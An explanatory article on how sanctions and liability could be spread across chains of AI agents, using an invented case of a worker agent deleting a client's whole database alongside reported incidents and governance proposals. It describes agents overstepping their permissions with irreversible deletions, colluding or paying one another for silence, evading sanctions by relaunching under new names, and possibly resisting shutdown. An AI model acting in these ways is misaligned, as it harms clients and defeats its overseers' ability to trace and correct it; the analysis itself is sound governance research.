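# Distributed accountability and collective sanctions in chains of AI agents

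## What a supervisory chain is and how sanctions reach it

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as editing files, sending messages, calling other software and spending money. Companies now run agents in groups, in which one agent splits a job into parts, assigns them to other agents and checks the results. A supervisory chain is a line of agents, people and organisations in which each assigns work to the next and is responsible for checking it. When an agent at the end of the chain causes damage, a penalty can fall on that agent alone, or also on those who supervised it, worked beside it or put it into service.

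A sanction here is any burden or restriction imposed for a breach, and a collective sanction falls on a whole group for a breach by one or more of its members. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) sketches how collective sanctions might work for AI. The agent that directly caused the harm would face the worst consequences, its supervisors would lose some capacity or come under extra monitoring, its peers may go on probation together, and the organisation's reputation would suffer.

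Collective punishment has a long history and a bad reputation. The Geneva Conventions forbid it in armed conflict, and modern criminal law mostly treats guilt as personal. Penalizing a supervisor who neglected to check is easier to defend, because checking was the supervisor's duty. The sketch by Leibo and colleagues includes both kinds of sanction, since peers are held accountable for failing to watch one another, while later agents from the same lineage may come under closer scrutiny without having done anything.

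Suppose a firm uses five AI agents to manage other companies' customer databases. A client asks it to clear out duplicate entries. The supervising agent turns the request into a task, gives it to a worker agent and approves the worker agent's plan without noticing that the plan's search rule matches every entry. The worker agent runs the plan and deletes all the client's records. Three peer agents had each seen a warning sign, but none reported it. One had the list of entries marked for deletion, which was hundreds of times longer than usual. Another had a log showing that the previous night's backup had failed. The third had a record of the worker agent using a password that gave it far more access than the job needed. The firm is the operator because it deployed all five agents, wrote their instructions and gave the worker agent the power to delete records.

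The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a similar case from April 2026. A coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 through the programming tool Cursor wiped the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, along with all its backups. A 30-hour outage followed. ACS, the Australian Computer Society, reported that PocketOS's founder blamed Cursor's maker and thought the cloud host, Railway, was arguably worse. The founder was also criticized. The agent's role was clear enough, and the dispute was over the responsibility of the people and companies around it.

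### Cause, responsibility, explanation and sanction

"Responsible" can mean several things. *What's my role?* (2024), on AI in safety-critical systems, divides responsibility into role, causal, legal and moral kinds, following a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. For a supervisory chain, it helps to ask separately who caused the harm, who was responsible for preventing it, who has to explain it and who bears the sanction.

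The worker agent caused the deletion because its command removed the records. But the command would not have run without the supervising agent's approval and the operator's grant of permission, and an alarm from any of the three peers might have stopped it. An event has many causes in this sense. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) repeats an example from the public administration scholar Melvin Dubnick, in which two people meet on a bus and later marry because a third passenger left the seat between them empty. That passenger helped bring about the marriage, but nobody would call the passenger to account for it.

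Being responsible for a failure requires some further connection to it. Cranefield and Oren distinguish forward-looking responsibility, the obligation to carry out a task, from backward-looking responsibility, which links someone's conduct to a failure. The supervising agent had the forward-looking kind, because its job was to check the plan. Whether the peers had it depends on whether the operator had told them to watch the worker agent; if not, they seem more like witnesses than culprits. People also dispute whether any of this language fits software. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) holds that an AI system cannot be morally or legally responsible for anything. On that view, "the supervising agent was responsible" means only that it had a checking task, and moral and legal responsibility lies with people and organisations.

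The duty to explain can fall on yet another party. The peers did least to cause the deletion, but they hold the log entries, so their accounts of it might be the most useful. Cranefield and Oren describe accountability as a process in which one party reports on its conduct, another questions it, and a judgment follows that may or may not include a sanction. In their invented example, a human operator questions a relief robot about supplies that arrived late after an earthquake. The robot had followed a rule that stopped it from requesting a fresh map, so the operator changes the rule and does not sanction the robot.

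Finally, the sanction need not correspond to any of the other three. *What's my role?* notes that a party can be vicariously responsible without having contributed causally, as when the law makes an employer answer for an employee. The client will probably seek its money from the firm, whatever the firm did or failed to do. Managers sometimes create this separation on purpose. In the RACI matrix, a planning tool that Cranefield and Oren describe, several people may be responsible for working on an activity, but exactly one is accountable for it.

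### From a warning to removal

Sanctions range from a note on file to permanent exclusion. They differ in how much they harm the target and how fully they can be reversed after a mistake.

| Sanction | What it costs the target | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Little in itself, though it may count against the target later | Yes |
| Added monitoring | Slower work and the expense of review | Yes, apart from the delay |
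| Capacity reduction: a cut in permissions, computing budget, transaction limits or number of tasks | The lost work and any income from it | Yes, by restoring the capacity; the lost work stays lost |
| Group probation: a fixed period of tighter conditions for every member, with worse to follow after another breach | The tighter conditions, and exposure to the next mistake of any other member | It lapses at the end of the period if nothing else happens |
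| Published record of the breach | Trust and custom | Only in part, since a correction rarely reaches everyone who read the record |
| Suspension | All work for the period | Yes, though clients may have left |
| Removal | All future work, and for an agent perhaps its stored memory and reputation | Seldom; readmission is possible, recovery of a deleted memory may not be |

After the deletion, the worker agent might face removal and the supervising agent might lose its power to approve bulk changes. The three peers might spend a month on group probation while the firm publishes an account of what happened.

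Researchers have designed graduated sanctions of this kind for AI agents. In *Deliberative Curation*, Johnson (2026) proposes rules for a knowledge base maintained by many agents, with sanctions that escalate from warnings through rate limits and suspended privileges to bans. An agent that merely appears to be malfunctioning is quarantined instead. Its votes count for less, but the fault is not held against it unless it persists. Johnson's simulation did not test these graduated sanctions. *Institutional AI* (2026), which concerns simulated markets, uses warnings, fines that grow with repetition, and suspensions of, for example, five rounds. Firms can also earn credit by complying and use it to reduce a penalty. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) used only removal and left throttling and temporary suspension to later work.

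The order of severity is rough because a sanction's severity depends on its target. A published record may lose a firm its next three clients but has no effect on a short-lived agent. Removing one copy of an agent hardly matters if the operator can start another in seconds. The possibility of reversing a sanction should carry more weight for the peers than for the worker agent, since the evidence against the peers is likely to be thinner. In *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), once someone has verified a breach, the agents that deal with the offender reduce its standing in proportion to the breach and restore it after the offender has made amends. The paper models this on a hunting band's treatment of one of its members, Cephu, which ended when he rejoined the band.

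### What a sanction can do

Deterrence prevents breaches because the agent expects a sanction and acts to avoid it, while containment limits what the agent can do, regardless of its expectations or goals. Johnson intends the same ladder of sanctions to do both. Agents with memory, and operators who pay attention, anticipate the next sanction and change their behaviour. For the rest, a rate limit at least slows harmful behaviour, and suspending a privilege caps the damage.

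The difference matters once a sanction goes beyond the worker agent. Taking away the worker agent's power to delete contains it. Putting the three peers on probation contains very little, because they deleted nothing, so it has to be justified by the expectation that they will speak up next time. However, agents that share an underlying model tend to make the same errors, a point Johnson raises about reviewers. If all five of the firm's agents run on one model, the others may well share whatever produced the faulty plan, and restricting the whole group would then help contain the problem.

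A sanction can also inform others. Another company can use a public record to decide whether to trust the firm with its data, and others may learn from the firm's experience. Cranefield and Oren cite Mark Bovens, a scholar of public accountability, who observed that an open process shows others in similar positions what people expect of them.

Sanctioning a failure is separate from paying to repair it. Cranefield and Oren list sanctions as one of four remedies for a failed service, alongside fixing the failure, compensating those it hurt and guaranteeing that it will not recur. Suspending the worker agent does not restore the client's records. Somebody has to rebuild them from invoices and old emails, and a fine on the firm pays for that work only if the money goes to the client. Leibo and colleagues also mention retribution, since people who have been harmed may want to see someone punished.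 That motive could lead to penalties for an AI agent that do nothing except satisfy this wish.

### How a sanction changes what an AI agent does

Unlike a person who is fined, an AI agent may not understand, remember or dislike a sanction. A sanction can change an agent's behaviour through the text the agent reads, further training, or a decision by its operator.

A sanction delivered as text comes closest to how sanctions reach people. A notice of the sanction appears in the agent's instructions, a memory file or a message from another agent, and it influences the agent's next actions along with everything else in its context. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) expect this to work on capable agents, which already adjust to costs and obstacles when pursuing a task. For it to work, they say, the penalty must actually help or hinder the agent's goals, and the agent must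 learn of it while operating.

Either condition can fail. Many agents keep no memory between interactions, so, as Johnson points out, a sanctioned agent may be unaware of the sanction a round later. Agents also do not value money or liberty by default, according to Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025), and some are insensitive to reputation too. Developers could try to build in these interests, but an agent that guards its own funds has a conflict of interest with the person it works for, and one that values its freedom has a reason to resist shutdown. In the simulated society of *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), the agent that drew most of the sanctions could read them but carried on. *Law at the Speed of AI* concedes that it is unknown whether disapproval from other agents changes an agent's later conduct.

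Training can work whether or not the agent remembers or minds the penalty, because developers give a negative reward for a bad output and the resulting update changes the model's parameters. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes an experiment by Chica and colleagues with simple pricing programs that learn by trial and error. Without intervention, the programs learned to keep prices high together. The experimenters then added a penalty to the learning rule whenever a program's price exceeded the market average, and collusion fell towards zero as the penalty grew. The sanction was therefore part of the learning process itself. Language models can learn a narrower lesson than the trainer intended, which Arbel and colleagues compare to a puppy learning not to urinate in the living room but still treating the bedroom as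 allowed.

Another drawback of training, in the case of the deleted records, is that the firm probably rents its model from a developer and cannot retrain it. The correction then has to come from the developer, which never supervised the task. Updating a shared model also changes every agent that runs on it, including the three peers, so retraining is a collective sanction even if no one intends it to be.

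Acting through the operator is the most dependable route, because the operator can rewrite the agent's instructions, withdraw its permissions, change its model or switch it off. After an agent made by the coding company Replit deleted data from a production database in July 2025, Replit's chief executive announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode (Fortune, 2025). These measures work whether or not the agent anticipates them. Johnson's protocol also relies on the operator at its higher levels, where it notifies the operator, who can pause the agent, fix it and resume it.

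Only training and the operator may therefore be able to influence an agent that has no lasting memory or interests. The operator can make up for the missing memory by pasting a record of past sanctions into every new session, but this gives the agent no reason to care about them. Any deterrent effect of sanctioning such an agent is on the people who run it.

### Why look beyond the worker agent

The simplest reason is that the worker agent has no bank account, so a judgment against it would yield the client nothing. Leibo and colleagues observe that AIs without property have nothing to lose. The firm, by contrast, has revenue and perhaps insurance.

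It may also be hard to identify which agent was responsible. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up the internet connection and calls in agents from other companies. Three months later, investigators come to ask about unauthorised use of a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents involved no longer exist, and nobody claims ownership of the one that approved the connection. Even an agent with a known name can avoid sanctions, since it might clone itself and obtain new credentials, or its developer might release a barely altered version with a clean record. Organisations can also avoid sanctions by closing and reopening under a new name, but this takes them longer.

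Records can fail in the opposite direction. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a log that shows one agent's call to an outside service but omits the agent that set the task. Anyone who relies on such a log will blame the worker agent because it is the only agent listed.

Failures can also come from bad supervision. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) poses almost the same case as the deleted records, asking who is accountable when one agent deletes a file at another's request. In an example from *RAILS* (2026), an agent with a limit on freight charges delegates to a broker agent, which delegates to a carrier agent, which agrees to fees above the limit. No settled rule determines which agent's record should show the breach. *RAILS* proposes grading delegation as conduct in its own right, so that an agent's record reflects whom it chose and on what terms. *Intelligent AI Delegation*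 (2026) warns of an "accountability vacuum" in long chains, because a human user cannot reasonably audit agents many steps away. If only the worker agent is sanctioned for deleting the records, the careless reviewer will stay in place and review its replacement's plans.

The people at the top of the chain are not always better targets for a sanction. They may be abroad, dead, untraceable or too poor to pay, as Arbel and colleagues point out, and even careful ones often cannot predict what their agents will do. Arbel and colleagues also offer a test for when a penalty should extend to an agent's peers. Suppose Betty misbehaves and her twin sister Anna is punished for it. If Betty does not care about Anna, this achieves nothing. If each twin is content as long as either of them gets her way, only punishing both will deter them. By this test, whether the firm should put the three peers on group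 probation depends partly on whether they and the worker agent pursue the same goals, which their operator may not know.

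## Schemes proposed for AI agents

Among the schemes proposed for AI agents, the one that Leibo and colleagues call relational comes closest to sanctioning a whole supervisory chain. It identifies an agent by whom it answers to, whom it works beside and which organisation it belongs to. After a failure, investigators determine which of these relationships broke down and base the sanctions on what they find. Under the alternative, which Leibo and colleagues call individualist, every agent has a permanent identity, and a wrongdoer loses its registration or deposit while similar agents continue to operate.

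### Enforcement by peers, supervisors and organisations

The relational system relies on agents to enforce sanctions on one another. Leibo and colleagues expect them to do so both as part of their role and out of self-interest, since they share in their organisation's reputation.

After the client's records were deleted, the firm would encourage the three peers to stop working with the worker agent. Inside one firm this adds little, because the operator can switch the worker agent off. Refusal would matter more between companies, where no single operator controls all the agents and other firms' agents could turn the worker agent away for months. Leibo and colleagues do not say who decides that an agent has caused harm, how long the refusal lasts, or what happens if the accusation is false.

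If the firm keeps the worker agent on probation, the peers also have to report any breach of its terms. For example, if the terms forbid deleting more than a hundred records at once, a peer that finds a larger deletion in the log has to report it. But the peers may be on probation themselves, and a peer loses by reporting a breach if the whole group then gets a harsher penalty. The scheme does not specify whether a peer that reports is exempt from the penalty. Idowu and colleagues, who adapt measures against human cartels to AI, would give immunity to the first agent that reports collusion and smaller benefits to those that report later.

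The supervising agent has to watch the worker agent more closely and correct it, because its own standing depends on doing so. For example, it might test every search rule on a copy of the database before approving a plan. Cutting the supervising agent's computing budget as a penalty would work against this, because it would have less capacity for checking just when it has more to check. Extra monitoring of the supervising agent avoids this problem, but someone has to do that monitoring, and the scheme does not specify how far up the chain that duty extends.

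The firm's own motive is to protect its reputation with clients. Leibo and colleagues argue that this motive leads an organisation to encourage ostracism and reporting. The same motive could just as easily lead the firm not to disclose the deletion, particularly if nobody outside can see its logs.

The companies that supply the underlying models could help with this. They are few and easy to identify, so Leibo and colleagues would have them check an agent's place in its chain, and any collective sanctions on that chain, before serving the agent. The suppliers would also make the agent's interactions visible to those overseeing it. The firm in the example rents its model, so the supplier could enforce a sanction on the firm's supervising agent even if the firm didn't cooperate. Leibo and colleagues assume that suppliers already do what such a system requires. An agent running on a freely downloadable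 model could avoid the check.

They do not test the scheme. They draw the idea of graduated penalties from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that manage a shared resource, such as farmers who share an irrigation system. She found that institutions with a range of sanctions tended to manage the resource better. Unlike many AI agents, those farmers remembered past penalties and had to go on living beside one another.

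### Where liability stops in a long chain

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper of February 2026, deals with chains too long for anyone to oversee from the top. In a longer version of the example, four companies each run one agent. The client's order goes to agent A, then B, then C, then D, which deletes the records. By default, liability follows the contracts, so the client claims from A's operator, which claims from B's, which claims from C's, which claims from D's. Each claim depends on the next operator's ability to pay, so if D's operator is bankrupt, C's operator bears the loss.

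A "liability firebreak" interrupts this sequence. At a point set in the contract, an agent must either accept full liability for everything downstream or stop and ask the human at the top for fresh authority.

If the firebreak is at B and B accepts liability, its operator owes compensation for any harm C and D cause, however carefully B chose them. This is a form of strict liability, and it means the client no longer has to trace the fault beyond B. The paper calls the liability "non-transitive" but does not explain whether B's operator can still recover the money from C's. If it can, the company that caused the loss may still end up paying for it. Otherwise, the operators of C and D have no money at stake, and B has to protect itself by choosing and checking them well. Either way, compensation is limited to what B's operator can pay.

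If B stops and asks, C and D do nothing until the client answers. The client learns that two more companies will handle its data, and can refuse or set a condition, such as no deletions without a fresh backup. That might have saved the records. But asking causes delay, and the number of questions grows quickly. If A, B and C each pass on their work in three parts, there are 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 handovers, and with a firebreak at each, one person would have to answer 39 questions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that people who receive too many such requests start approving them without real thought. It also warns against placing a person in the chain merely to absorb liability, and a client who has approved 39 requests without real thought is close to that position.

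Firebreaks therefore make the most sense where a mistake would be permanent, and the paper calls for stricter ones before an agent deletes a database than before it drafts an email. But the client in the example only asked the firm to clear out duplicates, which sounds harmless, so the stricter firebreak helps only if someone notices that the task includes deletion.

To back up these promises, an agent puts money in escrow before it starts. Whoever assigned the task then has a fixed period in which to challenge the result by depositing a matching sum. If software cannot resolve the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money. An error found after this period affects only the agent's reputation. The paper also proposes an explicitly collective emergency measure. When an agent's reputation drops suddenly or its behaviour looks suspicious, the system cancels access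 permissions across the whole delegation chain. After D's mass deletion, C would lose access too, whatever C had done. This is reasonable as containment, since nobody yet knows where the fault lies and the measure is easy to reverse.

### Ladders of sanctions

*Intelligent AI Delegation* is mostly about who pays. Other proposals focus on the steps between a first breach and exclusion. The most precise is the "governance graph" in *Institutional AI*, a framework paper that presents the theory behind the market simulations of the same name. The graph is a public map of the standings an agent can have and the events that move it from one standing to another. A monitoring program compares logs and messages with a published list of rules, and a second program applies the penalty.

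One rule for the firm's agents might be that none may delete client records without a second check. An agent that breaks it moves from Active to Warning, where it works under closer monitoring and minor restrictions. A further breach moves it to Fined, where it earns less or must leave money in escrow, and another moves it to Suspended. After each move, a cooldown prevents the same move from happening to that agent again for a time. An agent can return to Active through a voluntary compliance programme after a warning, credits for good conduct after a fine, or a formal procedure after suspension. The version used in the simulated markets let warnings and suspensions expire, and it cut severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%.

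The market paper, *Institutional AI*, also gives a condition under which the penalties should deter:

p × S ≥ Δπ

Here Δπ is what a company gains per round by colluding, p is the probability that evidence triggers a penalty within the monitoring period, and S is the expected loss from fines and suspension if it does. If collusion earns 100 a round and p is one in five, S has to be at least 500. The formula includes only one round's gain, so if the monitoring period lasts ten rounds, S would need to be closer to 5,000.

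The condition fits collusion much better than it fits the deleted records. The worker agent gained nothing by deleting them, so Δπ is zero and any penalty satisfies the inequality, but the records were still lost. A ladder of sanctions that begins with a warning is also poorly suited to cases where the first breach does all the harm. The framework paper partly allows for this, saying that content moderation may need quick, all-or-nothing intervention where a gradual response would allow irreversible harm. Its simplest graph has only two standings, Active and Suspended, but it treats a trivial slip and a disaster alike.

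Each agent holds its own position on the graph, so the sanctions are individual. A designer could make them collective by having the worker agent's suspension trigger a warning for the supervising agent. The paper does not propose this, and its rules would need an extra step to determine whether the supervising agent had contributed to the breach.

Johnson's protocol for shared knowledge bases gives little weight to breaches involving poor content and much more to coordinated manipulation or abuse of the system. Any agent or operator can look up its current standing, and ignorance of it is no excuse. Johnson also tries to separate broken agents from hostile ones. Errors that look random suggest a malfunction and lead to quarantine, while errors that consistently favour bad content suggest intent. An operator can also report its own agent as faulty. But the test for intent requires a series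 of errors. A single catastrophic deletion has no pattern, so the firm would have to work out what went wrong from the worker agent's instructions and logs.

Idowu and colleagues describe possible restrictions in more detail. Capability sanctions take away something the agent used to cause the harm, such as a communication channel, shared memory, access to a tool or the ability to plan many steps ahead. Participation sanctions limit whom the agent can deal with. Soft exclusion confines it to a probationary pool or a few partners, hard exclusion removes it for a set time, and permanent debarment is for severe or repeated offences. Capability sanctions suit the running example better, because the firm can withdraw the power to delete. Idowu and colleagues admit that it may be extremely hard to prove which agent produced a collusive outcome, or that any agent intended it. They also expect heavy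 sanctions to make agents avoid legitimate cooperation.

### Insurers that answer for an agent

*Insured Agents* (Hu and Chen, 2026) proposes that agents buy insurance from other agents. An insurer agent puts up a deposit on behalf of a working agent and charges it a premium. If the working agent causes harm, the insurer loses the deposit. In return, the insurer may inspect the working agent's private logs. Several insurers can share the work. For example, one might test how easily an attacker could manipulate the agent, while another checks its spending limits.

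Suppose a client loses 50,000 and the worker agent must contribute a deductible of 5,000. The client files a claim, and the insurer reads the logs. If the claim is valid and the insurer pays, it loses 45,000 after collecting the deductible. If it refuses, the client can go to an arbitrator, and both sides must post a bond. With a bond of 2,000 and an arbitrator's fee of 3,000, an insurer that refuses and loses the case is out 55,000 and also damages its reputation, so it does better to pay valid claims at once.

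Hu and Chen prove that everyone behaves honestly in their model under three conditions. The insurer's deposit must cover the client's loss. The agent's deductible plus the value of its future business must exceed what it could gain by misbehaving. The client must also find it worthwhile to pursue a valid claim, which they express as 2L + B > F, where L is the loss, B the bond and F the fee. This appears to count the loss twice, since compensation only restores what the client lost. The condition should be L + B > F. Even this would matter only if the winner paid the fee, but their rules charge it to the loser.

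A larger difficulty is that the model assumes an agent that chooses to misbehave for gain and an arbitrator who never errs. For an agent that makes honest mistakes, the benefit would have to come from the insurer's vetting and higher premiums for careless operators. Insurance may also weaken the operator's reason to take care, and agents built on the same AI model could all fail together and exhaust the insurers' deposits. Hu and Chen acknowledge both problems.

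This still sanctions one party for what another did, but the insurer agrees to it beforehand, sets a price for it and can inspect the agent it insures. The peers in the relational scheme have none of these protections.

| Scheme | Who bears the sanction | For what | Which sanction | On what proof | How standing returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leibo and colleagues | The agent that caused the harm, its supervisors, its peers, the organisation and later agents of the same lineage | Causing harm, failing to supervise or monitor, or belonging to the lineage or organisation | Ostracism, reduced capacity, extra monitoring, group probation, loss of reputation | Not specified | Not specified |
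| *Intelligent AI Delegation* | The agent that accepted liability, or each link in turn | Failure anywhere downstream | Compensation, loss of deposit, lower reputation, cancelled permissions | Signed records of each handover, with a panel for disputes | By rebuilding reputation; no set procedure |
| *Institutional AI* | The agent that broke the rule | Breach of a published rule | Warning, fine, suspension | Logs and messages, which a monitoring program checks | Compliance programme, credits, formal restoration |
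| Johnson | The agent; its operator receives notice of serious cases | Breaches weighted by severity | Warning, rate limit, suspended privileges, ban; quarantine for faulty agents | Recorded conduct and patterns of error | Repair ends a quarantine; operators can fix and resume an agent |
| Idowu and colleagues | The colluding agents | Collusion | Negative rewards, loss of tools or channels, exclusion | Signs of collusion, with attribution still unsolved | Temporary exclusion ends; debarment does not |
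| Hu and Chen | The insurer, and the agent through its deductible | Harm to a user | Loss of deposit and deductible | Private logs, then an arbitrator | Not specified; a bad record raises the premium |

### Starting again under a new name

All these schemes attach consequences to an identity, so they are weak against an operator that copies a sanctioned agent under new credentials. A person who loses a licence can't change identity as easily, because they keep the same fingerprints and acquaintances. An operator can also run agents under many names from the start (a Sybil attack), so that losing any one name hardly matters.

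Under Johnson's reputation score, an agent with a bad record can raise its score by taking a new name. The score is α / (α + β), where both values start at 1, α rises with each good outcome, and β rises with each bad one. If every outcome adds one point, an agent with two good outcomes and eight bad ones scores 3/12, or 0.25, but would score 1/2, or 0.5, under a new name. New names also weaken insurance. Hu and Chen count future business among the things that a dishonest agent stands to lose, but an agent that can win the same business under another name risks little more than its deductible.

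Stopping this requires a way to decide when a new agent is really the old one. The individualist system treats an agent as new if it starts from default settings, carries over no memory and has its own cryptographic keys. The firm could meet that test by wiping the worker agent's memory and issuing new keys, while still running the same model on the same faulty instructions. Idowu and colleagues consider it an open question when an altered model becomes a different agent. Courts would face a similar question in deciding which AI counts as the wrongdoer.

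The proposed remedies all make a new name less valuable or more expensive. This also burdens some people who have done nothing wrong, such as a student with no record and little money who is launching her first translation agent.

Leibo and colleagues suggest a permanent public record of which agent or operator created each new agent, so that anyone can trace a replacement to its source. Keeping the record would cost an operator almost nothing. On its own, though, it only helps people who check it, and anyone evading sanctions has a strong reason to leave the parent out. It is also unclear whom to list when one company supplies the model, another trains it further and a third provides the data.

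In the relational system, a new agent inherits its creator's reputation, and a sanctioned agent cannot supervise it. A "child" of the worker agent would need another organisation to take it in and share the risk of collective punishment if it caused harm. This would make the record much harder to evade. But an agent with a disgraced creator would start under suspicion however good it was, while a large company's new agent would enjoy trust it had not earned. The student has no reputation to pass on, good or bad, so she may struggle to find an organisation willing to take the risk.

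Johnson instead restricts all newcomers, including the student. A new agent has the minimum voting weight, cannot review or dispute other agents' work, and submits its contributions to a queue for extra scrutiny. This removes most of the advantage of moving from 0.25 to 0.5, but it does not stop an operator with enough names. If a newcomer's vote counted for a hundredth of a trusted agent's, a hundred newcomers would match that agent. Johnson accepts that creating agents costs almost nothing and that waiting is a weak barrier to a patient attacker, and therefore also suggests limiting how fast anyone can create identities and charging operators to register.

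Requiring a deposit for each agent makes it expensive to operate under many names. If each agent needs 1,000 in escrow, a thousand names require a million, and an operator that abandons a name after a proven breach forfeits the deposit. Some existing networks already take such deposits. An honest operator eventually gets the money back but cannot use it in the meantime. At an interest rate of 10%, a deposit of 1,000 costs the student 100 a year, and a wrong decision could cost her all of it. Insurance would replace the deposit with a premium. Hu and Chen point out that a new developer could pass an insurer's audit without first building up a long record. She would still have to pay the premium and open her logs to the insurer.

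Registration ties the name to someone who is harder to replace. Leibo and colleagues describe one version in which a registrar checks the operator's identity, and an operator under sanction can launch new agents only on probation. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes registering every agent as a legal object attached to at least one identified person or company. It argues that current technical protocols can show that an agent exists and has permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. For the student, registration might mean little more than a form and an identity check.

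Registering operators seems the most useful of these remedies against renaming, because an operator with a thousand agents would still have one record. But it depends on institutions that hardly exist yet. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe the identity registries and reputation systems on the open internet as largely immature. No authority there can make everyone join, and agents that rate one another can collude to inflate their scores. Reid and colleagues say that even among cooperating companies, tracing a failure requires a shared identity system and logs that each company signs and nobody can secretly alter. Signing a log commits a company to its account of events but doesn't prove that the account is true.

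Registration also fails when nobody can find the operator, which Leibo and colleagues expect to be common. They would register such an agent itself, so that a court could seize its funds or revoke its permission to operate. They also worry that poor people might sell their verified identities to AI agents, and suggest making credentials non-transferable. Deposits and limits on newcomers still work when the person behind a name is unknown, but they are the remedies that burden the student for other people's misconduct.

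## Economic theory of penalising a whole group

In *Collective Sanctions* (2003), the legal scholar Daryl Levinson offered a justification for penalising a wrongdoer's peers that does not assume every member of the group did wrong. He argued that group members are well placed to identify, watch and control the wrongdoer, and that the threat of a penalty gives them a reason to do so. The authority in effect delegates policing to people who can do it more efficiently.

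*Collective Responsibility* (Miceli, 2013) describes an old English law that required the residents of a village to raise a "hue and cry" after a robbery and to repay the victim if they failed to find the robber. *Of Sinners & Scapegoats* (Dillbary and Miceli, 2023) traces the modern theory to Richard Posner, a judge and economist, who thought collective liability suited societies where people had little privacy and knew what others were doing. He added that a group can pay a larger fine than any one member could.

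AI agents that share logs are a little like those villagers. Each of the three peers had seen a warning sign before the client's records disappeared. But Levinson's argument covers only members who can learn something useful and act on it, and there are fewer clear historical cases than one might expect. Lanni (2017), in *Collective Sanctions in Classical Athens*, finds that the argument explains why the Athenians punished whole boards of magistrates. Most of their other collective sanctions aimed to deter wrongdoers directly, without relying on colleagues to restrain them.

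### Teams whose individual effort nobody can see

*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) studies the case where an authority can see what a team produced but not what each member contributed. Suppose four agents clean a database. Each can check its own part at a cost of 6, and each check makes the result worth 10 more to the client. If the agents split the value of the result equally, an agent that checks receives only 2.5 of the 10 it adds. It loses 3.5 by checking, so no agent checks, even though each check would be worth more than it costs.

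Holmstrom's remedy is a contract under which the whole team loses its pay if the result falls short. With all four checks done, the team earns 40, or 10 each. If one check is missing, everyone gets nothing, so an agent that skips its check saves 6 but loses 10. Holmstrom has a principal outside the team keep the 30 that the team did produce, because if the agents could share it, each would get 7.5 and skipping would pay again.

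No agent has to watch another in this model, because the penalty motivates each agent's own effort. But an agent that expects a colleague to skip a check has no reason to do its own, because the pay is lost anyway. The outsider also profits when the team fails, which gives a client or operator a motive to find fault. *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) shows that Holmstrom's result does not generally hold when agents dislike risk. A "massacre" contract punishes everyone except one member when the result is poor. Few people would call it fair, but if the team must keep all the money, it produces efficient effort in more cases than any alternative.

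Ray's *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* applies incentive theory to AI. In his model, a designer chooses both the number of agents and their rewards and penalties. A designer facing a different environment should change the size of the team but not the rewards and penalties. This remains true when a supervising agent manages the team, in which case the best supervisors should work with the best workers. However, Ray assumes that the agents respond to rewards and penalties, so for many agents the model would describe their operators instead.

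Varian's *Monitoring Agents with Other Agents* (1989) adds peers to the theory as monitors. His main example is the Grameen Bank of Bangladesh, which lent to small groups of villagers who guaranteed each other's loans. The bank could not tell who was creditworthy or working hard, but the neighbours often could. The villagers also chose their own groups, as Dillbary and Miceli note, so they could keep out anyone they distrusted, whereas the firm's agents cannot choose their peers.

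*Peer Monitoring and Credit Markets* (Stiglitz, 1990) credits peer monitoring with much of the Grameen Bank's financial success, but points out that it moves risk from the bank to the co-signer, who is less able to bear it. Under a group penalty, a small company whose agent works with other companies' agents would be in the co-signer's position.

Shared liability may also be insufficient unless group members can report on one another. *Is Grameen Lending Efficient?* (2002) concludes that joint loans are inefficient unless the bank also asks borrowers about one another. These reports help even if borrowers can agree on what to say. Joint liability with reporting is efficient when borrowers collude against the bank but cannot enforce contracts with one another that depend on outcomes. AI agents might not meet that condition, because software can hold a deposit and release it automatically.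 Agents could therefore make binding agreements to pay one another for silence.

### A worked example

Suppose the worker agent and its three peers each belong to a different company. The figures here are illustrative. The worker agent can save its company 10 by skipping a check, but this damages some of the client's records. The largest possible penalty is 30, perhaps because each company has put down a deposit of that size. The client can trace the damage to the worker agent only 20% of the time. The expected penalty is therefore 0.2 × 30 = 6, which is less than the 10 saved, so the company profits on average when its agent skips the check.

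Damage is easier to notice than to trace. If the client notices it 80% of the time and then takes 30 from each of the four companies, the worker agent's company expects to lose 0.8 × 30 = 24, so the breach is no longer profitable. This works without any of the peers having to watch or report anything.

Records sometimes suffer the same damage when nobody has skipped a check. If this happens in 5% of periods and the client cannot tell the difference, the four blameless companies together lose

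0.05 × 0.8 × 4 × 30 = 4.8 per period,

or 1.2 each. If the client penalised only the company it could trace, mistaken penalties would cost 0.05 × 0.2 × 30 = 0.3.

Whether a loss of 4.8 per period is reasonable depends partly on how often the worker agent has a chance to gain from a breach. If the chance comes up once in fifty periods, blameless companies lose 4.8 × 50 = 240 for each breach that the scheme prevents. The client receives what these companies lose if the penalty is a fine paid to the client, but nobody receives it if the penalty is a capacity reduction.

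Much of this cost is avoidable. With a penalty of 14 on each company, the worker agent's company would still expect to lose 0.8 × 14 = 11.2, and accidents would cost the group 2.24 per period, less than half as much. Better logs could reduce the cost further. If the client could trace 40% of breaches, a penalty of 30 on the worker agent's company alone would have an expected cost of 12, which is enough to deter the breach, and the peers would pay nothing.

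The group penalty also deters less if another member is already breaking the rule. Suppose the client notices each piece of damage independently but takes the 30 only once per period. A second breach raises the chance of a penalty from 80% to 96%. This adds 0.16 × 30 = 4.8 to the second company's expected loss, but the breach saves it 10. A group penalty can therefore keep all members following the rule while they expect each other to follow it, but once one member breaks it, the others have a reason to do the same.

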